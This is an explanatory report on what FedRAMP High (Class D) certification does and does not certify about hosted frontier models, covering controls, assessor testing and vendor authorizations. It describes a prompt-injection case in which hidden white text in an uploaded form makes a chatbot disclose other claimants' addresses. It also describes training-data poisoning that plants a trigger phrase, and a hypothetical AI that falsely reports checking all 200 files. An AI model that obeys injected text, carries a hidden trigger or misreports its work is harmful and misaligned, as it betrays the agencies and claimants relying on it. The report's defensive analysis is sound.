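# What FedRAMP High authorizations of hosted frontier models certify

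## How FedRAMP works and what "High" means

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the United States government's program for assessing the security of cloud services that process unclassified federal information. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. Cloud companies document how they protect their services, outside firms test those protections, and agencies reuse the results instead of each starting from scratch. In July 2026, about 660 services held FedRAMP certification, according to FedRAMP (2026). Some of them give agencies access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, on Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds.

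Suppose a benefits agency is considering a chatbot, advertised as "FedRAMP High", to answer its staff's questions about case files and draft letters to claimants. The official who has to decide wants to know whether the case files will stay private, whether the service will stay up, whether the letters will get the law right, and whether a claimant could hide text in an uploaded document that makes the chatbot reveal somebody else's file. Because of what FedRAMP is designed to measure, the label is decent evidence about privacy and uptime, weaker evidence about resistance to hidden text, and almost no evidence about the accuracy of the letters.

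### The three things the program protects

Federal information security has three objectives. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to see information can see it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability means that the people who need it can get to it in time. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a 2004 standard that officials usually call FIPS 199, has agencies rate each objective by the harm that its loss would do. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's technical standards.)

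A loss rates Low if its adverse effect on the agency, its assets or individuals would be "limited", Moderate if the effect would be "serious", and High if it would be "severe or catastrophic". Under the standard, "serious" covers cases where the agency can still perform its primary functions but much less effectively, where there is significant financial loss, or where people come to significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury. A page of office opening hours would rate Low for confidentiality because the hours are public. A system that dispatches ambulances could rate High for availability even if it held no secrets. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the system as a whole takes the highest of its three ratings.

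"High" began as a rating of an agency's information and the system that holds it, based on how much damage a security failure could do.

A chatbot that gives a claimant the wrong filing deadline ordinarily breaches none of the three objectives. Only the right person saw the reply, nobody tampered with it on the way, and it arrived promptly. Counting false output as a loss of integrity would stretch the term, because integrity in the standard is about improper modification or destruction of information, and a model can write a false sentence without modifying anything.

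### From the provider's evidence to the agency's decision

The provider, the company that runs a service, gives the first account of the service's security. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) call for a package that describes the service and explains how the provider meets each applicable requirement and checks that it does. Most of these requirements come from a NIST catalog of numbered controls. The package must also include a real or sample copy of the report that agencies will receive from then on. The provider must verify the package within the seven days before applying and is responsible for its accuracy, even where a consultant wrote the text.

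An independent assessor, for years usually called a "third-party assessment organization" (3PAO), then tests the service. Under the U.S. Code, assessors "analyze, validate, and attest to the quality and compliance of security assessment materials" from providers. The assessment must be no more than three months old when the provider applies, but an assessor can update one that is up to nine months old by reviewing what has changed. The assessment normally recurs every year. The provider hires and pays the assessor under a commercial agreement that does not include the government. This arrangement is common in auditing, but it gives agencies a reason to read the assessor's report rather than just note that one exists.

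For a High certification, a sponsoring federal agency next reviews the evidence. If it accepts the risk, it signs an authority to operate (ATO), which is its decision to use the service in its own system. It sends the signed letter to FedRAMP, which checks the package for completeness and grants the certification. FedRAMP describes the sponsor from then on as "just another customer". This order makes the misunderstanding easy, because an agency has accepted the risk before every High certification, but only for its own use of the service.

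Our benefits agency therefore needs its own ATO. Draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) published for comment in May would require an agency to complete its authorization before it uses a cloud service in a federal system, work from the existing package, and review the provider's guide to secure settings. They would also bar agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need, though agencies could still ask questions. The agency is thus supposed to make its own decision while presuming that the security evidence is adequate. The package does not cover the agency's own part of the system: which databases it connects to the chatbot, who may log in, and what it does with the answers.

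### What the law defines

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The statute (44 U.S.C. 3607) defines a FedRAMP authorization as a "certification that a cloud computing product or service has" either "completed a FedRAMP authorization process, as determined by the Administrator" of GSA, or "received a FedRAMP provisional authorization to operate, as determined by the FedRAMP Board". The authorization package is the essential information an agency can use to decide whether to authorize a system.

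When FedRAMP explains the law, it tends to quote only the first part, which suits its argument because completing a process is plainly different from being approved for use. The second part does contain the words "authorization to operate", but I do not think this changes much, because the authorization is provisional and comes from a board rather than from the agency that will put its data into the service. Under either part, the certificate records that a service went through a security process, not that it suits a given task.

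In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP reported that providers often mistook an "authorization" for a government-wide ATO, and that federal employees often believed they could use any "authorized" service without their agency's oversight. Some security officials assumed that FedRAMP or another agency was monitoring the service for them, and a few had not read the package. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* also rejects the belief that authorization meant "a blanket risk acceptance that applied across the entire federal government".

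### Why "High" became "Class D"

FedRAMP addressed this problem by changing its terminology. It first proposed two designations, each with six numbered levels. Commenters found this more confusing than the old system, and the numbers could also be confused with the Defense Department's own impact levels. In February 2026 FedRAMP settled on a single name, FedRAMP Certification, and on letters instead of numbers. According to the FedRAMP (2026) changelog, the new labels went live on its Marketplace, the public list of services, on May 4.

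| Older label | Label since 2026 | Agency systems for which FedRAMP presumes the package adequate |
|---|---|---|
| None (new pilot tier) | Class A | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk |
| Low | Class B | Most Low systems |
| Moderate | Class C | Most Low or Moderate systems |
| High | Class D | Most systems, whatever their impact level |

The relabeling changed no requirements, so a service that was "High" in 2025 did not become safer or weaker when it became "Class D". The requirements are changing separately, through a new rulebook called the Consolidated Rules for 2026. According to FedRAMP's summary, the rulebook makes large adjustments to what providers must do to keep a certification, leaves them to define most of the organizational requirements that FedRAMP used to set within the controls, and replaces their plans for fixing known weaknesses with a list of the weaknesses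 they accept. The letters separate the provider's class from the agency's impact level, which the old label combined. An impact level describes what a breach of the agency's system could do to the agency, while a class describes how much evidence the provider has committed to supply about its offering, and how often. FedRAMP's guide to the classes allows an agency to put a Class C service into a High system if the agency adds its own protections to make up the difference.

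The same guide says that classes "indicate the level of assurance provided, not the level of security". A lower class doesn't necessarily mean weaker security, since a company with an excellent security team may see no business reason to pay for Class D. But a Class D certificate is still real evidence of security work. A provider must implement the security practices for its target class as well as document them, and an outside firm tests them. FedRAMP describes Class D as meant for services whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives. The strength of the evidence depends on what the package contains, and FedRAMP describes certification by the older route as "a point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork".

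That older route has the name Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalog. FedRAMP is replacing it with one called 20x, which relies more on automated and continuing measurement of a service's security. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* and its summary of the 2026 changes together give this schedule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | The Consolidated Rules for 2026 take effect, with most of them optional at first for Rev5 services |
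| January 1, 2027 | New Rev5 applications must follow the 2026 rules |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| February 1, 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that do not fully follow the 2026 rules lose certification |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date, unless FedRAMP receives other direction |

According to FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027 for a new authorization*, a provider seeking a new Rev5 certification must have its complete package in active review by June 2027. In most cases, a sponsoring agency must also have signed an ATO by then.

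The replacement is not ready for Class D. In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) expected to pilot a 20x version late in the year and to offer it formally in early 2027. By late November the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance, in *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), was reporting that the pilot had been delayed to January 2027 and that this phase of the work would run through at least June. New applicants for the top class could therefore find the old route closed before the new one opens. The large clouds will wait longer because they run their own data centers, and FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* defers rules for such providers to the 2027 edition. Their existing certifications continue in the meantime. In the U.S. Code as of March 2026, however, the section that defines a FedRAMP authorization lapses on December 23, 2027, a year before the earliest date those certifications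 could end. The schedule seems to depend on Congress renewing the law or on the program being able to continue without it.

### Providers, developers and the path of a request

A hosted model usually involves two companies. The provider runs the cloud service and holds the certification, and the developer trained the model. When an agency uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft is the provider and OpenAI is the developer. Google fills both roles when an agency uses Google's own model on Google's cloud. A developer can also sell a cloud service directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, which FedRAMP added to its list of AI services for priority review in September 2025. The statute defines only the provider, as an entity that offers cloud products or services to agencies, so training a model does not by itself make a company a provider.

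A request to a hosted model roughly follows this path. A caseworker types a question into the agency's application. The application adds standing instructions and perhaps some pages from the case file, then sends everything over an encrypted connection to the provider's service, with a credential that identifies the agency's account. The service checks the credential, may run the text through a content filter, and passes it to the servers that run the model. The model generates a reply, which the service may also filter before sending it back. The service logs the exchange, and depending on the product and its settings, the log may hold the full text or only the account, time and size. If the agency has given the model tools, such as a database search, the reply may be a request to use one. The application then runs the search and sends the results back to the model.

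A security assessor can examine most of this path, including the credential check, the encryption, the servers and the log, much as in any other cloud service. FedRAMP's definitions (2026) treat whatever an agency supplies for processing or storage as federal customer data, which includes the question and the case pages. Only the step where the model generates the reply is new, and describing it requires some additional terms.

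Model behavior is what the model outputs or does, such as whether the draft letter gives the claimant 30 days to appeal when the law allows 60. Robustness is how well the model keeps behaving as intended when the input is unusual or hostile. A model that states the deadline correctly when asked in plain English, but wrongly when the question is full of typing errors, lacks robustness. Misuse safeguards are the measures that stop people from using a model to do harm, including training the model to refuse, filtering content and monitoring for abuse. For example, they can lead the chatbot to decline to write a fake agency email that asks claimants for their bank passwords.

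Alignment properties concern whether the model honestly pursues what its developer and users intend, within the limits they set. Suppose the caseworker asks the model to check 200 files, and it checks 150 but reports that it checked them all. The agency now has a false record, but no security alarm goes off because there was no intruder and no data leaked.

In the opening example of prompt injection, a claimant uploads a medical form with a line of white text, invisible to the caseworker, that instructs the chatbot to add other claimants' addresses to its summary, and the chatbot does so. This is a failure of robustness that can lead to an ordinary breach of confidentiality, so it involves both model behavior and security. If the agency lets the chatbot access only the file the caseworker has open, the chatbot has no other addresses to disclose, even if it follows the hidden instruction.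 An assessor can test that access limit without learning how easily the model can be fooled.

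## What the security controls require of a hosted model

The limit on which files the chatbot can open is an ordinary security control. To earn Class D certification by the Rev5 route, a provider must account for 409 such requirements, made up of 190 base controls and 219 enhancements. FedRAMP's 2026 certification rules list them by their numbers in the NIST catalog. For example, AC-6 is the base control on least privilege, the principle that users should have no more access than their work requires. The enhancement AC-6(8) applies that principle to running software.

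Descriptions of the High tier usually give the total number of controls as 410. When FedRAMP proposed changes to the High baseline in March 2026, the baseline still included CA-5, which required a plan for fixing known weaknesses. FedRAMP has since abolished those plans and dropped CA-5, which seems to account for the whole difference between 410 and the current total. A service that already holds Class D moves to the new rules at its first assessment after January 1, 2027, unless it adopts them early, so most current certificates are based on the older list.

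The requirements fall into 18 families. The third column counts those that an assessor must examine every year.

| Family | Requirements | Yearly | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC) | 50 | 19 | Accounts, permissions, remote access |
| Awareness and training (AT) | 6 | 0 | Security training for staff |
| Audit and accountability (AU) | 27 | 20 | Logs and their protection |
| Assessment, authorization and monitoring (CA) | 15 | 2 | Security assessments, penetration tests |
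| Configuration management (CM) | 34 | 9 | Settings, inventories, control of changes |
| Contingency planning (CP) | 35 | 1 | Backups and recovery from outages |
| Identification and authentication (IA) | 30 | 9 | Proof of who is signing in |
| Incident response (IR) | 24 | 6 | Handling and reporting of incidents |
| Maintenance (MA) | 12 | 1 | Repair work and the tools for it |
| Media protection (MP) | 10 | 0 | Disks and other storage media |
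| Physical and environmental protection (PE) | 26 | 1 | Doors, power, fire and water |
| Planning (PL) | 7 | 0 | Security plans and rules for users |
| Personnel security (PS) | 11 | 0 | Screening and departure of staff |
| Risk assessment (RA) | 13 | 3 | Risk analysis and vulnerability scans |
| System and services acquisition (SA) | 25 | 2 | Development practices, outside services |
| System and communications protection (SC) | 35 | 16 | Network boundaries and encryption |
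| System and information integrity (SI) | 35 | 12 | Flaws, malicious code, monitoring, input checks |
| Supply chain risk management (SR) | 14 | 0 | Suppliers and authenticity of components |
| Total | 409 | 101 | |

The "training" in the second row is for employees, not models. No control family is about the accuracy, fairness or honesty of a system's output. NIST published this revision of its catalog in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and if the controls apply to a model's behavior at all, it is through requirements NIST wrote with other software in mind.

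Many of the requirements contain blanks. AU-2, for example, requires the provider to specify which types of event its system will log, without naming any. FedRAMP used to fill in most of these blanks. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced the end of that practice, on the grounds that providers were treating fixed minimums as targets. Providers who had to do something every 30 days aimed for every 30 days, even where their commercial services might do it daily. Providers now fill in most of the blanks, and FedRAMP and agencies can review the result. This may well improve the security of ordinary software. With a hosted model, it also means two providers can satisfy the same control while only one applies it to the model.

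### One prompt on its way through the service

Suppose a caseworker pastes a claimant's psychiatric evaluation into the chatbot and asks for a one-page summary.

The caseworker first has to sign in. IA-2 requires a system to identify each user uniquely and verify that user's identity, and two of its enhancements add a second factor, such as a code or a smart card. If the caseworker signs in to the agency's own application, the provider's certification doesn't cover that login.

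In FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, AC-3 requires the service to enforce the access rules the organization has approved, and AC-6 limits access to what a user's tasks need. AC-6 also covers processes that act on a user's behalf, which matters when a model can search databases or run code. Under AC-6(8), software may not run with higher privileges than the person running it. This control has one of the few parameters for which FedRAMP kept its own value, which covers all software except what the provider explicitly documents as an exception. Within the provider's service, a search tool called by the model should not open files that the caseworker could not, unless the provider has documented that tool as an exception.

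Encryption protects a psychiatric evaluation on the network (SC-8) and on disk (SC-28), and SC-13 requires the provider to decide what cryptography each use needs and implement it. The government tests encryption modules against the FIPS 140 standard. Under the 2026 rules, FedRAMP expects tested modules only for sensitive data and no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive. Providers must document where they use these modules. An agency that handles psychiatric evaluations has to read that document, because the certificate alone no longer means that a tested module protects every prompt.

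The model cannot summarize encrypted text, so the text ordinarily sits in readable form in server memory while the model works. The same servers may also be handling other customers' requests. SC-39 requires the system to keep running processes separate, and SC-4 requires it to prevent leaks through shared resources. Language model services often cache partly processed prompts to avoid repeating work, and an assessor could use SC-4 to check that nothing from one customer's cache can appear in another customer's session.

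The service also logs the request. Under AU-2, the provider chooses which events to log, and under AU-12, the system records them. AU-3 requires each record to establish what happened, when and where, what caused it, the outcome and who was involved. A record showing that a certain account called the model at 10:42 and received a reply would meet these requirements without including any of the prompt or the summary, so the required log may not help the agency find out later why a summary was wrong. At Class D, AU-10 also requires the provider to be able to prove who sent, received, changed or deleted data, which is useful in a dispute over a leak.

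SI-4 requires the provider to monitor the system for attacks and unauthorized connections. Class D adds 14 enhancements, including one on unusual traffic and one on covert attempts to send data out. These should help the provider notice a server that starts sending case files to an unfamiliar address. They don't help it catch a summary that reports a diagnosis the psychiatrist had ruled out, because that summary goes to the intended caseworker over the usual connection.

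IR-4 requires the provider to detect, analyze and contain incidents and to recover from them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that providers now have to report an incident to FedRAMP only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The law firm reads the change from "potential" to "likely" as narrowing what providers must report. If the evaluation reaches another customer, the provider must report the incident. The invented diagnosis leaves the original file intact and private, so on an ordinary reading the provider doesn't have to report it, even if the claimant loses benefits because of it.

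### How an assessor tests a control

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) divides the assessor's work into verification, which establishes that the measures in the provider's documents exist, and validation, which establishes that they work. In FedRAMP's example, verification would show that a firewall has rules for blocking traffic, and validation would show that it blocks traffic. For encryption on the network, an assessor could inspect the configuration that requires it and then try to connect without it. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not simply review documents or screenshots. Providers may use representative samples if they explain them, so a test of 50 servers can represent thousands.

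A pass means that the control is, in the words of CA-2, "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome" for the system's security and privacy requirements. The desired outcome matters most for a model, because an assessor needs one to test against. AC-3 has a clear one, which is that the service denies access to an account that lacks permission. The controls do not state one for a summary of a psychiatric evaluation, so an assessor has no basis for passing or failing the summary.

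A service can also hold a certificate without having passed all 409 tests. The assessor's overall summary must include failures and disputed findings, and the next assessment must revisit any control that had a negative finding. Under FedRAMP's assessment guidance, assessors should also describe the risks and limits that matter to a potential customer, what they examined, how they examined it, and the evidence for each result. The summaries go into the provider's package.

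As the table shows, assessors have to examine only 101 of the requirements every year. They must examine the rest at least once every three years, although FedRAMP recommends covering everything each time. The yearly list includes sign-in, permissions, encryption, logging and incident handling, but not the base control on developer testing or any of the supply chain family. A provider may replace its model several times in the three years that can pass between reviews of those controls.

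The 20x route would produce fresher evidence. It replaces the control list with Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes such as restricting network traffic and logging changes. For Class D, FedRAMP's rules require at least four automated ways of checking each indicator and a record of results covering at least 18 months. These requirements govern how often and how thoroughly the provider checks its security, but the checks would not measure the accuracy of the summaries.

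### The case that the controls reach the model

There is a serious argument that an assessor who followed the controls conscientiously would end up testing the model too. Nothing in the catalog exempts models, and FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) puts in scope everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The servers that run the model clearly handle the prompt. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine how the model processes the prompt and replies to it.

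Several controls then seem to apply. SI-10 requires the provider to check the validity of inputs, and NIST's discussion of the control mentions that such checks prevent injection attacks. CA-8 requires penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and one of its enhancements adds red-team exercises that simulate real adversaries. Real adversaries are already testing prompt injection as a way to steal sensitive information and gain access to systems, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026). Class D also includes CA-2(2), on specialized assessments, whose options include malicious user testing and assessment of data leaks.

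The argument also applies to the weights and the company that trained them. SI-7 requires checks for unauthorized changes to information as well as software, and weights are information. SA-11 requires developer testing, and SR-3 requires a process for finding and addressing weaknesses in the supply chain, which surely includes an outside model developer. RA-5 requires the provider to look for vulnerabilities. Federal law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control, and a model that discloses files in response to a hidden instruction seems to fit that definition.

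This is a good argument about what the controls permit, since an assessor who wanted to attack the chatbot with hidden text could cite half a dozen of them as authority. But a certificate is evidence only of what every certified provider had to do, and on that question the argument is much less convincing for some threats than for others.

### Prompt injection

Input validation dates from a time when programs expected inputs of a known form, such as a date or a name of reasonable length. In a classic injection attack, someone types a database command into a name field, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. The standard fix is a parameterized interface, which sends the name separately from the command so that the database cannot treat the name as part of the command.

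NIST's catalog has an enhancement for this, SI-10(6), "injection prevention", but Class D does not include it. Including it would not solve the problem, because a language model reads its standing instructions, the caseworker's question and the pages of the claimant's form as a single sequence of text. Developers can train the model to give less weight to commands in the form, but it has no separate channel whose contents it is certain to treat only as data. A white-on-white sentence asking for other claimants' addresses would also pass the usual input checks, because its characters and length are valid. A provider could add a content filter that looks for such sentences and count it toward SI-10, but the control does not require one.

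Penetration testing comes closer, since the testers are supposed to think like attackers. FedRAMP (2022) last revised its detailed instructions for these tests in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Schellman, a firm that performs the tests, explains in *A Breakdown of FedRAMP Penetration Test Guidance 3.0* (2022) that testers must cover six attack vectors. These go from outside the company to its staff, from outside to the service, from a customer's account to the provider's management systems, from one customer's account to another's, through mobile apps, and through software on customers' machines. A tester could send the model hidden instructions along several of these routes into the system, but could also complete all six without prompting the model.

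In the benefits agency's case, the test might not cover the route. The claimant uploads the form to the agency's own application, and the provider receives what looks like a normal request from an account in good standing. If the provider itself offered an assistant with file uploads, the same attack would fall within its assessment scope. How much an agency can learn about injection from the certificate therefore depends partly on who built the application around the model.

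The current text of CA-8 doesn't settle the question either. It leaves blanks for how often to test, which components to test and which red-team exercises to run. CA-2(2) lets the provider choose one or more types of testing from a list, such as vulnerability scanning or load testing, and leave out malicious user testing. FedRAMP's only note on penetration testing is that it counts as vulnerability detection and is subject to the same rules.

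Those rules are changing in a way that helps the case for coverage. The older RA-5 requirement, as FedRAMP quoted it when proposing revisions in 2026, was to scan operating systems, databases and web applications, including their programming interfaces, every month. Providers had 30 days to mitigate high-risk findings, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. Such a scan can find that a model's interface accepts an expired credential, but it doesn't send the model forms with hidden instructions.

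FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* replaces the scans with a broader duty to continuously find and fix vulnerabilities and related exposures, and FedRAMP's summary of the 2026 changes refers to "all potential weaknesses". The new rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, a date FedRAMP (2026) set to match a directive from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The directive ranks flaws by whether they are publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit them, whether an attack can be automated and how much technical damage it does.

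Under the broader duty, the effect of the hidden text matters. If it gets a claimant somebody else's file, it has defeated an access control, and a provider that knew of the problem could hardly deny that it was a vulnerability. If it only makes the chatbot describe a weak claim as a strong one, no security control has failed. Even in the first case, RA-5 and CA-8 set no pass mark, such as a maximum share of hidden instructions that a model may follow, so assessors could disagree about whether a model that resists 99 attempts in 100 is acceptable.

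People who work on securing AI systems tend to describe the work as an extension of existing practice. *Security and Risk Assessment of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based AI Systems*, from Peraton Labs, the research arm of a government contractor, argues that classic controls and penetration tests have to be extended to a model's interfaces, instructions and guardrails. In a public comment on AI agents, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) argued that existing frameworks do not fully address systems in which the agent itself is open to attack. Peraton Labs has a commercial stake in the debate and the foundation has a political one, but if the present controls already required such tests, there would be little to extend.

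### Tampered weights

The controls protect much better against someone altering the model after it arrives. A provider can compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the numbers changes, and compare it with the original whenever it loads the model. SI-7 and its first enhancement call for this kind of check, and both are on the yearly list. Class D adds CM-14, which forbids installing components without verifying a digital signature, though FedRAMP's note on it allows hashes where signatures are unavailable. SI-7 and CM-14 both leave the provider to specify which files it checks, so the provider has to list the weights, though it would be odd to omit them.

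A hash cannot show that the original model was sound. If someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data so that the model behaves badly whenever its input contains a certain phrase, the poisoned model's hash will still match every time it is checked.

The remaining controls cover the supply chain and developer testing. When a provider relies on third-party resources, FedRAMP's scope rule requires it to document how it uses and configures each one, why it uses it, and what it does to reduce the potential impact on federal customer data. This documentation is helpful, but a provider can write it without examining how the model was trained. SR-3 requires a process for dealing with supply chain weaknesses but leaves its content largely to the provider. SR-4, the catalog's provenance control, would require records of where a component came from and how it changed, but it is not on the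 Class D list.

SA-11 requires whoever develops a system or component to test its security and privacy controls at a depth the provider specifies. One of the two enhancements at Class D calls for static code analysis, in which a program checks source code for mistakes. This works on the software that serves the model but not on the weights, which are numbers, not code. The other enhancement, threat modeling, requires the developer to think through how an attacker might proceed. A careful developer would include poisoned data, but the enhancement doesn't require it.

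### False and harmful outputs

The case is weakest for outputs that are false, biased or dangerous but disclose nothing. The catalog again contains a control that looks relevant, SI-15 on output filtering, but it is absent from the Class D list. SI-15 requires checks that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. Including it might not achieve much, because it suits programs whose proper output is known in advance, such as a database query that should return one record and returns 10,000. An agency that asks a chatbot to draft a letter has no expected text to check the draft against.

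FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (January 2024) describes moving AI services to the front of its queue. According to the draft, authorization considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data that a provider protects. It does not certify "the nature or quality of the functionality", or that the product is the best fit for an agency's needs. Agencies were to evaluate those matters themselves, using a much broader set of criteria.

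The draft has little formal authority. FedRAMP marked it "pre-decisional" and, according to its changelog, removed the framework's page on January 28, 2025, citing President Trump's order rescinding earlier executive actions. The draft also left room to ask AI providers for extra information, such as performance metrics, so functionality was not wholly outside the program's interest. Still, FedRAMP described the limit as applying to all its authorizations, not just those for AI, and the 2026 scope rule is based on the same three objectives, so the draft's statement remains a fair description of the program.

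### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has been working on a series of AI control overlays that would address some of these gaps. Its August 2025 concept paper, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, describes an overlay as a control baseline tailored to a particular use, with details specified and guidance added. NIST first called the project COSAiS, then renamed it COSIS in October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

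NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes planned overlays for five use cases: assistants based on large language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. The overlays will apply the existing catalog to components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings, drawing on NIST's work on attacks against machine learning. They would specify many of the details that the controls leave open. For instance, an overlay could specify that SI-7 covers weights or that red-team exercises under CA-8 include hidden instructions. A provider that followed the overlay would then find it much harder to pass those controls without testing the model.

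Progress has been slow. NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, it produced *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for discussion at a January workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that score claims for likely fraud. As of its October 2026 update, the project page listed no public draft of any overlay, and nothing beyond the concept stage for chatbots.

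Even a finished overlay would not address the accuracy of the letters, because the project covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. The only planned step toward addressing misuse is in the overlay for developers. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) raises the possibility of mapping the catalog to a draft guide on managing the misuse of powerful models, and describes the resources for this as pending.

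An overlay also would not bind anyone by itself. NIST invites organizations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. FedRAMP could adopt an overlay for all providers. An agency acting alone would find it harder to impose one on a certified service if FedRAMP's draft rules from May take effect. The agency could still follow the overlay in its own application without asking anyone, and that may be the more useful place to deal with hidden text in uploaded forms.

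### What the rules leave unknown

The rules set a minimum, and some providers surely do more. One provider might have listed prompts among the inputs it validates under SI-10, hired a red team that spent a month on hidden instructions, and fixed what the team found, while another with an identical certificate might have done none of this. The documents that would show the difference are in the certification packages, which are not fully public. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) notes that this information usually remains the provider's intellectual property and is not federal information.

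Some of the secrecy also has a security reason. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) lets FedRAMP require providers to hand over details of vulnerabilities that would probably lead to exploitation if they became public. A list of the hidden instructions that work on a government chatbot would be an example.

Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP's public Marketplace has shown the third-party resources within a service's assessment scope, how the provider uses each one, and whether it has its own certification. Readers can therefore learn that a service depends on someone else's product, but not what an assessor did to test it. To learn that, the benefits agency would have to obtain the package and read what the provider entered under SI-10, SI-7, CA-2(2) and CA-8, and what the assessor reported about each.

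## What Microsoft, Amazon and Google had authorized

To ask for a package, the benefits agency has to know which one covers its chatbot. FedRAMP's public records are not much help because they are organized by cloud. FedRAMP's *United States Coast Guard* page, for example, lists "AWS GovCloud" and "Azure Government (includes Dynamics 365)" among the offerings the Coast Guard has authorized. Each of those clouds contains roughly a hundred services, and the entries would look the same whether the Coast Guard used them for payroll, a language model or both. The dates don't help either, because FedRAMP dates the certification of Amazon's ordinary U.S. regions to May 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT's release.

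For more specific information, outsiders rely mostly on what the providers publish about themselves. Microsoft lists a service, Amazon lists a service and the models on it, and Google lists services, finished products and models. "FedRAMP High" means something slightly different for each of these.

### Azure OpenAI

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a commercial version, which agencies can also use, and a separate version called Azure Government. Customers of both access OpenAI's models through a service called Azure OpenAI.

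Microsoft (2023) announced on August 1 that its commercial cloud's FedRAMP High authorization now included Azure OpenAI. The Joint Authorization Board, which approved cloud services for FedRAMP at the time, made the decision. Its members were the chief information officers of GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Microsoft listed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the image generator DALL-E as models that agencies could build into their applications, but it said the board had approved the service.

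Azure Government followed a year later. In *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024), dated August 12, Microsoft again described the service as joining an existing authorization, but this time it also described one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as "included as part of" that authorization. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the same approval to September 2024. Microsoft probably merged it with the Defense Department's approval, which likely came in early September.

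The Defense Department rates cloud services on its own scale of Impact Levels. Azure OpenAI had authorization at Levels 4 and 5, which cover controlled unclassified information, by September 2024. It received authorization at Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret, in February 2025, and approval for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud around the same time. FedRAMP has no role in classified systems, so the 2025 headline about "all" classification levels combines decisions by several authorities.

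Microsoft also publishes a list of the services within its audit scope, last updated in October 2025. It lists Azure OpenAI once under the commercial cloud and once under Azure Government, without naming any models. The assessment documents might be more specific, but they are on a private website. Microsoft grants access to individuals after confirming that they have a sales relationship with the company, and forbids them to share what they find.

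### Amazon's list of models

Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs models from many developers. GovCloud is an isolated part of AWS that U.S. citizens operate on U.S. soil. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (August 1, 2024) announced that Bedrock had High authorization in GovCloud's western region. AWS told agencies they could now use large language models through Bedrock, but did not name the models.

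The names came almost ten months later. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), posted on May 23, announced approval for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku and for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The approval extended to four features of Bedrock:

- Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps
- Knowledge Bases, which supply a model with an agency's own documents
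- Guardrails, which filters what goes into and comes out of a model
- Model Evaluation, which helps customers compare models

At Amazon, each model evidently needs a separate step, because there would have been little to announce if the service's authorization had already covered every model on it.

In the next large round, two open-weight models from OpenAI (models whose weights anyone can download) and four of Nvidia's Nemotron models became available in GovCloud on April 29, 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was available there by the end of May. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced High approval for all of these models on June 25. Agencies could therefore access the first six models for eight weeks before AWS announced their High approval.

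AWS sends its GovCloud customers to one page for the regions where each model runs and to another for each model's certification. The certification page, *Amazon Bedrock models*, groups models by developer and has one column for Moderate in the ordinary U.S. regions and another for High in GovCloud. In May 2026, before the OpenAI and Nvidia approvals, it listed 41 models from seven developers, with 49 marks across the two columns. Nine of the models were versions of Claude, with 13 marks between them. A model can have at most one mark in each column, so at least four of the nine had High, and some had only one of the two certifications.

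### Google's services and products

Google had two large certifications before it introduced Gemini. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* dates the Google Cloud certification to December 2019 and the certification for Workspace, Google's suite of email and office programs, to October 2021. Both are now Class D, and Coalfire Systems is their independent assessor.

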